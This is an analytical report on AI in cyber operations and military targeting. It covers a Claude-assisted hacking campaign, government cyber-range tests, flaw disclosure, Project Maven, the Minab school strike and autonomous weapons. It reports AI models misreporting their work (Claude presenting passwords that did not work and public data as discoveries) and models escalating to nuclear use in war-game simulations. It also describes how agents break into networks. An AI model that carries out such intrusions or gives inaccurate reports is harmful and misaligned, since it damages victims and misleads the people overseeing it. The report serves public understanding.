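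The human operators chose the targets and built software that ran several copies of Claude at once. Claude surveyed the networks, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them, then stopped for approval. In one example the model worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and authorising the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and worked out which systems each one opened. At one technology company it searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value. That took the model two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to steal. Claude also kept records of the whole operation. The group seems to have handed its access to the networks to other teams afterwards.

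Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but people made the most important decisions: whom to attack, when to break in and what to take. The group relied mostly on publicly available security tools, so the model mainly saved it labour. The same approach could let states with skilled hackers pursue more targets at once, and let states with few hackers try operations they previously could not staff.

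Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. An intelligence agency usually has time for this, but a commander has much less when deciding whether to send aircraft over a border based on a model's report that the enemy's radar is off.

Anthropic could investigate because the model ran under accounts it controlled. It spent ten days mapping the campaign and closing accounts as it found them. It also alerted the authorities and some of the victims. It could not have done any of this if the group had used an open-weight model. The published account relies on Anthropic's view of events, and Anthropic sells Claude to defenders. Anthropic suspects that attackers use other frontier models in similar ways, but it can see only how its own are used.

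### Tests on simulated networks

Researchers can measure a model's abilities more carefully on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built several. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026. AISI reported that in the same round of tests, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level security tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

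A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment, in three of ten. AISI noted that its estimate of what frontier models can do may change with a later version of the same model. A government that tests a model only at release could miss such a change.

The Last Ones had weak defences, and AISI acknowledged that its early ranges lacked the defensive tools and active defenders of a well-protected network. AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for the hardest so far, a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title took control of the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

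According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack run took 15.4 hours and cost only $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The researchers gave the models a goal but no instructions for reaching it. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results are more relevant to a state with a less restricted version than to an ordinary customer. A bigger limitation is that the test had no human defenders. An important military network would have people watching it, and they might notice an intruder within 15 hours. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. AISI had turned off one group of protections for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended.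 On the other hand, AISI did not test a model working with a skilled human attacker, and Zorz reports AISI's view that bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the results.

In another test, Irregular, a company that evaluates models for security risks, asked GPT-6 Astra to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that people are poor at judging how hard a task will be for a model. SecurityWeek reported that the model discovered two zero-days by itself in OpenAI's own testing.

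On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on computer security, called them a major step change. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells all organisations to reassess their risks.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

For most of 2026, these abilities did not show up clearly in the number of real attacks. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

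That had changed by late November. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September, with incidents in several sectors. Attackers were combining legitimate security-testing software with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to commercial models. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of these tools. On 5 December it added that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, Newsweek).

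The attacks the NCSC described were much less sophisticated than those in AISI's tests. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the tools gave attackers only what they could already have obtained. But the software worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. It was also easy to detect, and the agency thought that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Many organisations have neglected such practice, so attackers have not needed a frontier model.

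The NCSC gave no figure for the size of the rise. Its evidence comes from attacks that victims noticed, so it would under-represent those by a careful intelligence service. Booz Allen, a contractor, mentions reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the threat, and in its report it urges the United States to speed up work on AI for both attack and defence.

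British officials expect the cyber threat to worsen. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing what they want. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) reports that the agency's head warned in November of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

Much depends on how quickly open-weight models, which anyone can download, gain the abilities of frontier models. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, and it found a smaller gap in later tests. Those later tests covered progress only up to February 2026, and AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the jumps frontier models made after that. Some developers are trying to keep cyberattack abilities out of open-weight models. China's Moonshot removed cyberattack material from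 the training of its latest model, according to The Next Web.

### A list of thousands of unpatched flaws

A company that uses its models to search for security flaws in other people's software builds up a long private list of them, which no AI company had a few years ago. Each entry can help the people who maintain the software repair it or help an attacker break in.

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before others had similar models. Anthropic reported that it had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse, are part of many commercial, government and military systems, and volunteers maintain some of the most important ones.

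The company publishes running totals and a ledger of individual findings. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of 97 patches, according to a copy that Openwall (2026) preserved. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled to 4,458.

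An independent count of the ledger found fewer fixes. In November the security company VulnCheck found 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The two figures add up to 5,083, almost exactly Anthropic's total, so the disagreement is about how many flaws maintainers have fixed. In VulnCheck's previous count, reported in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), the ledger had 202 fixed entries when Anthropic's summary gave 421. Since then Anthropic's figure has risen by 208 and the ledger's by only 15. It is more likely that the ledger is updated slowly than that repairs have nearly stopped, but outsiders cannot easily check.

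Not every finding is a serious flaw. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by November, but that share includes flaws that someone had already reported and others that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without this check. Garrity found that, among flaws whose severity both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings and confirmed one vulnerability. In November, Anthropic lowered some of its totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

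The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. He also disputed that Mythos is better at this work than other models (Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). The ledger partly addresses the complaint about missing details by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint for each finding, which readers can later compare with the full details. Until those details are released, readers cannot tell from the fingerprint whether the flaw is real.

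The details are kept secret because publishing them would help attackers first. Under the process Anthropic describes, three groups learn of a flaw before it is fixed: Anthropic's own staff, six outside security firms and the software's maintainers. Maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public. VulnCheck notes that Anthropic can extend this by 14 days if the maintainers are making progress, and can change the deadline in unusual circumstances.

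The software flaws that Anthropic has found but not yet reported may be the most dangerous. In November it had 37,966 candidate flaws, and its outside firms had reviewed about a sixth of them. The company says that many flaws confirmed by experts remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. The people who could fix those flaws do not know they exist. A foreign intelligence service would have good reason to steal the list of confirmed, unreported flaws, and the US government might also want to see it.

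### How governments decide whether to disclose a flaw

Governments have faced this choice for decades, because their spies also look for flaws. In the United States, an interagency board decides under rules called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the White House published in 2017. The board includes the intelligence agencies as well as departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Energy. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs its secretariat. Members consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw and how much harm it could do. They weigh these risks against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations, and vote if they cannot agree.

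The government reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023 but not how many it had kept secret. The rules allow agreements with foreign or private partners to restrict what the government can disclose, so a flaw that a company supplied in confidence might never reach the software's maintainer through this route.

China relies more on compulsion. Since 2021 it has required companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days of learning about them. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry shared these reports with China's main civilian intelligence service. The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers only flaws that the government itself holds. Anthropic sets its own disclosure policy, and the process's review board has no say over a flaw unless the government finds or receives it.

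When an intelligence agency keeps a software flaw secret so it can exploit it, others can steal the means to do the same. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years until an unknown group stole the agency's tools. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but many computers still lacked it two months later, when criminals used the stolen technology to spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment. Hospitals in England had to cancel about 19,000 appointments.

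AI probably weakens a common argument for keeping software flaws secret, which is that rivals seldom find the same ones. In a 2017 study of more than 200 zero-days, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders would discover only about 5.7% of a typical stockpile within a year. Several companies and governments now have models that can search the same code, however, and Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before the company reported them. If flaws no longer stay secret for long, governments have less reason to store them but more reason to use them quickly.

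### The NSA and Claude Mythos

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, collects foreign intelligence and helps protect military networks, and it wants Mythos for both jobs. The fullest account is *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), apparently a New York Times article that other outlets republished. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far more difficult without Mythos. Current and former officials also described tests of whether the model could hack into highly protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said that giving up Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". The agency kept its access despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic products.

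In June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, adds that the engineers were teaching officials to use the model and building custom applications. Possible targets included networks in China and Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations.

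The reports agree that the NSA has Mythos and is exploring its use in cyberattacks. They give no example of a foreign network that the NSA has broken into with the model, but such a success would almost certainly be secret.

Helping the NSA hack foreign networks does not violate either of the limits Anthropic defended in its dispute with the Pentagon, which were on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It may still put the company in an awkward position, because Anthropic promises to report the flaws it finds to the software's maintainers. If the NSA uses the same model on the same software, it may find some of the same flaws and want to keep them secret. Anthropic would then be helping the NSA exploit flaws that it is asking volunteer maintainers to fix.

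### Will defenders or attackers gain more?

Anthropic defends releasing such models by arguing that the abilities that help attackers also help defenders. Defenders own the code, can search it for flaws before they release it, and can fix a flaw once for every customer. They can also get a head start if the developer gives them a model early, as Anthropic did. Anthropic reported that, as a result, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, suggests that AI could also detect intruders and automate part of the response.

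But a head start may not last long. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, though GPT-5.5's release caused far less alarm.

Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks attackers will benefit more from AI for now. He argued in September that defenders cannot use AI as freely and that autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. An attacker whose model crashes a computer can try another one, but a hospital whose defensive model wrongly shuts down its records system suffers the same disruption an attack could have caused.

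Slow patching strengthens his argument. A model can find a flaw in hours, but someone then has to confirm it and write, test and release a patch. Every user then has to install the patch, and Anthropic's figures for patched flaws do not measure whether they have. A published patch can even help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Finding more flaws therefore makes software safer only if people can patch and update it at a similar pace, and the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch suggest they cannot yet.

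The delay will affect some organizations more than others. A cloud company can update its own servers centrally, sometimes within hours. An air force may have to test a change to an aircraft's software for months before letting the aircraft fly. A small water company may have equipment whose maker no longer exists. In a war between two states with similar models, the water company's customers could be in more danger than either side's best-protected military networks.

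## Target selection and battle planning

Armed forces also use AI to choose targets for ordinary bombs and missiles. They mostly use decision-support systems, software that analyses information and recommends targets or actions for a person to approve. That person can in principle reject every bad recommendation, but doing so takes time and often requires information from other sources. Weapons that attack without a person's approval raise further problems.

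### From sensor to strike

Drones, satellites and radars supply images and signals, and intelligence staff add intercepted messages and written reports. Software combines all this on one map and picks out possible targets, such as a missile launcher or a command post. It may also rank them and suggest which aircraft or missile could reach each one. An officer then decides whether the attack is lawful and worthwhile, and approves or rejects it. After the strike, new images show what was hit.

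Errors can occur at any of these steps. A database may still list a building under its former use, or image software may mistake a bus for a launcher. The officer may see only a summary that leaves out the reasons for doubt. If nobody studies the images afterwards, the same error can affect the next target.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington think tank, cites a 2022 estimate by an executive at a commercial satellite company that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after staff protests, and Palantir became the main contractor.

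Maven is now a large programme, and its best-known product is the Maven Smart System. The version used by Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around possible targets in live video. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user selects a target, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all in one program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to need eight or nine systems for this.

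The system saves a great deal of labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The exercises provide little evidence about accuracy. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers in the same corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Newer models are probably better, but the Pentagon has not published comparable figures for them.

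In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a "program of record", which gives it a long-term place in the budget. The department asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in 2027. CSIS estimates that about 80,000 people use Maven, based on an earlier count and Palantir's claims about its growth.

### What language models add

Older image-recognition software learns to find particular kinds of object, such as trucks or aircraft, while a language model can work with almost any text. It can answer an analyst's question about the battlefield, connect an intercepted message with a vehicle in a photograph, or draft several plans of attack. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at one of the US intelligence agencies, told Manson that language models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections made by image software.

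An anonymous official at the same agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Together, the two gains would make targeting 50 times as fast. These figures come from someone inside the programme and measure only speed.

AI models have become good at some of this work. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested whether models could, for example, work out where people were from fragments of information. On some military and intelligence tasks, the models could do what previously only a few highly trained experts could. At the US Army War College, faculty panels gave four commercial models the oral examination that senior officers take, and no examiner failed any of them. But a model that can discuss strategy at that level may still have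 no way of knowing that a target's use has changed, such as when a barracks has become a clinic.

Language models also make a kind of mistake that is harder to notice. When an image model draws a box around the wrong object, a reviewer can check the picture. A language model can produce a guess that reads like an experienced analyst's reasoned judgment, and the reviewer has to check the original reports to find out that the reasons are poor.

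### Lavender

The most detailed allegations about AI and target selection concern Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine in April 2024, relying on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. After staff checked a sample of several hundred and found the system about 90% accurate, they said, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

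If all these figures are correct, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly on the list. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Those wrongly listed included police, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name. The officers also said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it attacked, so a strike on someone listed by mistake could kill a whole family.

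The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently check every target. Both sides agree that the system exists but disagree about how officers used it. A written rule requiring independent checks doesn't show that officers had time to do them, and six officers may not have seen how every unit worked.

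Lavender is not a commercial language model. The military built it, though it also rents storage from commercial cloud companies.

### The raid on Venezuela

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas in January 2026. The following month, the Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Anthropic would not say whether Claude had been used in any particular operation.

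Nobody has publicly explained what Claude did, and CSIS could not specify which Palantir system the military had used. Claude might have summarised documents before the raid or helped choose which sites to bomb, and the company's responsibility would be very different in the two cases.

### The war in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of the US strikes. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said Maven helped identify priority targets and choose weapons.

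Claude was the language model inside Maven when the war began, but the Pentagon used at least one other during the war. In June 2026 the US government asked a court to dismiss an environmental lawsuit against xAI's data centre in Mississippi. In a sworn statement for the case, Stanley wrote that a government version of xAI's Grok was running in Maven and supported missions "including targeting" (quoted at length in Akram-Boshar (2026), *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*). He also wrote that Maven had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*.

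Stanley's statement does not show which strikes Grok helped with. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes that he did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions by itself. The government also had a reason to emphasise Grok's importance, because it was arguing that the data centre was vital to national security.

The fast strikes did not produce a quick victory. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, had reportedly told the White House that US forces had mostly run out of listed targets. Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success.

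### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, at least one US missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 dead, and Iranian state media reported 182.

US forces seem to have thought the site was still part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that public information showed a school there, and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Anyone who compared recent images with old ones could have noticed the change. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that one analyst had noticed changes years earlier, but the people planning the strike missed the analyst's note, and the military's separate systems did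 not share information properly.

Reports conflict on the role AI played in the Minab strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Officials cited in other press reports listed over-reliance on AI as one of the causes. But Semafor's sources blamed people working from outdated information, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot such as Claude was probably not decisive. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision.

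Most of these claims could be true at once. Software could have recommended the site because of an old record, and a person could have approved it after looking at the same record. In that case the approval would have satisfied a rule requiring a human decision, but it would not have given the children any more protection.

Neither Palantir nor Anthropic has accepted blame. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has said he does not know what part Claude played, and in June he stressed that a human makes the final decision (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

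The Pentagon has investigated the school strike in Iran but not published its findings. Investigators sent them to Central Command in April, and an official told Egypt Independent that they were delayed because the failures went back years and needed more study. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and the findings were still secret on 26 November. An official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school, though studying a complicated failure can take months.

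### How much review is possible?

A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. One reviewer could not examine targets properly at that rate, but an army can employ more. At ten minutes per target, the reviews would take about 167 hours of work, which would require seven people on duty at all times, or 21 people in eight-hour shifts. If two people had to check each target separately, the army would need 42.

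Ten minutes may be enough to compare two satellite photographs, but it is not enough to estimate how many civilians live in a block of flats. At four hours per target, the army would need 500 people working eight-hour shifts. That is a quarter of the size of the 2003 targeting team, so a large military has enough people to review targets carefully if it chooses to.

The 86-second figure is also the pace of the strikes, which may differ from the time anyone spent reviewing each one. Planners usually prepare many of the targets for an opening attack weeks or months ahead. That leaves more time for checking, but also more time for the information to go out of date.

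The number of mistakes depends on how often the software is wrong and how many of its errors the reviewers catch. Nobody has published an error rate for Maven in Iran. The table uses the 10% reported for Lavender and two lower rates, chosen for comparison.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrong targets per 1,000 | Left if reviewers catch half | Left if reviewers catch nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
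| 10% | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Even a 1% error rate, if nobody caught the errors, would produce about 130 wrong targets among the 13,000 that US forces hit in the first month. A wrong target may be an empty field or an occupied school, so the number of deaths can't be calculated directly from the number of errors.

Reviewers catch errors only if they have information the software lacks or notice something it missed. If both rely on the same outdated database, ten more minutes of review may not help. Someone has to order a new photograph or call the analyst who knows the area.

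### Automation bias

People tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when they have evidence against it, and to overlook problems the computer does not flag. Psychologists call this automation bias.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had help from an automated system that was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to point out an event, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the system. When it made a wrong recommendation, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though the other instruments showed the error.

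More recent experiments have used military tasks. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) briefly showed people images of possible targets and asked them to tell enemies from civilians and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell.

Experience with AI can affect how much people trust its advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, and those who knew a little more tended to trust it too much. This overtrust levelled off among those who knew the most. The results suggest that a short training course could leave an officer worse off than no training.

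None of these participants was an officer whose mistake would kill someone. Real officers have more training and more reason to be careful, but they may be tired, under attack and expected to get through a long list. An army could measure the problem by adding known false targets to the list during exercises and counting how many its reviewers reject. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

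People also make mistakes by ignoring a computer. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack.

### Language models in simulated crises

In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how language models would behave with more control over military decisions by having them play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. Each turn, the models chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested, which are now several generations old, tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and some occasionally used nuclear weapons.

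In a similar experiment published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands. OpenAI's model was usually cautious but became much more aggressive when the game had a deadline.

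Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested decisions closer to those in a targeting system. They turned 136 real conflicts since 1945 into anonymous scenarios with legal problems, such as a military target beside a hospital, and asked nine models what to do. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the cases where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. Three models small enough to run on a laptop complied in 31% to 38.5%. The most common violation was disproportionate force. Most violations happened because the model did not recognise that a rule applied, which suggests that better prompts or checklists could prevent some of them.

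Refusal rates were a poor guide to how often the models complied with the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude refused 8.1%, but Claude complied more often in the scenarios it answered. All three commercial models refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union.

The scores may also be biased because the three language models that graded the answers, using checklists written by military lawyers, were among the nine models tested. A model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

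In another test, which imitated the Minab strike, the evaluation company Vals AI found that Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69% to 72% of simulated trials, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). This does not establish what happened in February, when the Pentagon was using an older model. The rate also depends heavily on what the researchers tell the model about the building. If they describe it as a naval base, the model may be reasoning well from bad information.

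It is hard to infer real behaviour from any of these simulations. A model may respond to a crisis as if it were a game or a story, where a nuclear exchange is more interesting than long negotiations. Researchers choose which actions are available to the model and what information it receives. They also usually let the model make the decision, while an officer using Maven could reject its advice. Studies that follow a model over several turns resemble a real campaign somewhat more closely. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), for example, counts how often models strike civilian and dual-use sites.

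Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues for testing the whole system, including the data, the screens, the officers and the pace of work. A model that does well on 136 carefully written scenarios could do much worse when tired staff must process thousands of its answers. The simulations are most useful as warnings of what to test, such as the effect of a deadline.

### Could these systems reduce civilian harm?

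Human judgement is a low standard in some of these cases. In August 2021 American analysts watched a car in Kabul for about eight hours and decided that its driver was a terrorist. He was an aid worker, and an American drone strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The analysts had far more than ten minutes, but they interpreted what they saw as support for what they already believed.

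Software could help prevent this kind of mistake by comparing old and new images of every site on a target list, searching for signs of a school or clinic, and warning an officer when the latest information is several years old. Such a check might have saved the school in Minab. Software can also show civilians, friendly troops and the target on one map, or suggest a smaller weapon.

Maven could also make civilians safer if commanders used the time it saves to check each target more carefully. Its founding director, Drew Cukor, said that before such systems, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In Iran, commanders seem to have used much of the saved time to strike more targets. If software halves the error rate but lets an army strike ten times as many targets, the army will make five times as many wrong strikes.

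There is little direct evidence that these systems reduce civilian harm. No military has published figures comparing civilian deaths per strike with and without them. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up the same errors. He thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He also said that militaries don't get features that protect civilians because they rarely ask suppliers for them.

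According to a more hopeful analysis of the school strike in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and lacks only the institutional commitment. A supplier could make responsible use somewhat easier by building in warnings about old data and keeping records that investigators can examine. The military would still have to turn the warnings on and give its officers time to read them.

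## Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Someone still decides to launch it and usually sets the area it may search and the kind of target it may attack, but nobody decides to attack the particular vehicle or person it hits. With a decision-support system, by contrast, a person approves each target.

### Classes of weapon

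The Pentagon sorts these weapons by what the operator does, however advanced the software is. Its definitions come from *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets, but the operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. The Pentagon counts this type as autonomous because it can attack without anyone's approval.

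| Class | What the operator does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or a specific group of targets | Many guided missiles; the American Switchblade 600 drone |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | Watches, and can stop an attack | The Phalanx gun that defends warships; Patriot air defences in automatic mode |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | Nothing more after activation | Israel's Harpy drone; Russia's V2U drone, according to Ukrainian intelligence |

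The Harpy has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, so a weapon can be autonomous without modern AI. Radars are relatively easy to identify because they transmit distinctive signals, but telling a military truck from a civilian one is much harder.

Some weapons could belong to more than one class. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission alone, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator had to approve each attack. A change of orders or settings could make the same drone autonomous. A 2021 UN report suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer denies that they were acting autonomously.

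The phrase "specific group" is also ambiguous. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scatters before they arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what the commander selected.

### The parts of an autonomous drone

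An armed drone needs four functions to work autonomously. Sensors, such as cameras and heat detectors, collect information about its surroundings. Recognition software identifies objects in the images, and navigation software steers the drone, sometimes by comparing the ground below with a stored map. The fourth function is deciding whether to attack, which can follow a simple rule such as "attack if the object is inside this area and the software is at least 90% sure that it is a tank".

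A general AI company could most easily help with recognition, since it has the staff and computers to train image models. It would also need military images. Reuters reported that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected about two million hours of battlefield video from drone crews by the end of 2024. A cloud company could store such video and rent out the computers to train models on it. Chatbots like Claude and ChatGPT are poorly suited to steering a drone in its last few seconds, but engineers could use them to write and test the software that does.

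A company's hardware can end up in a weapon without the company's consent. Ukrainian military intelligence reported that the V2U carried a small Nvidia computer, a product that robotics companies buy for civilian machines.

### Jamming and edge deployment

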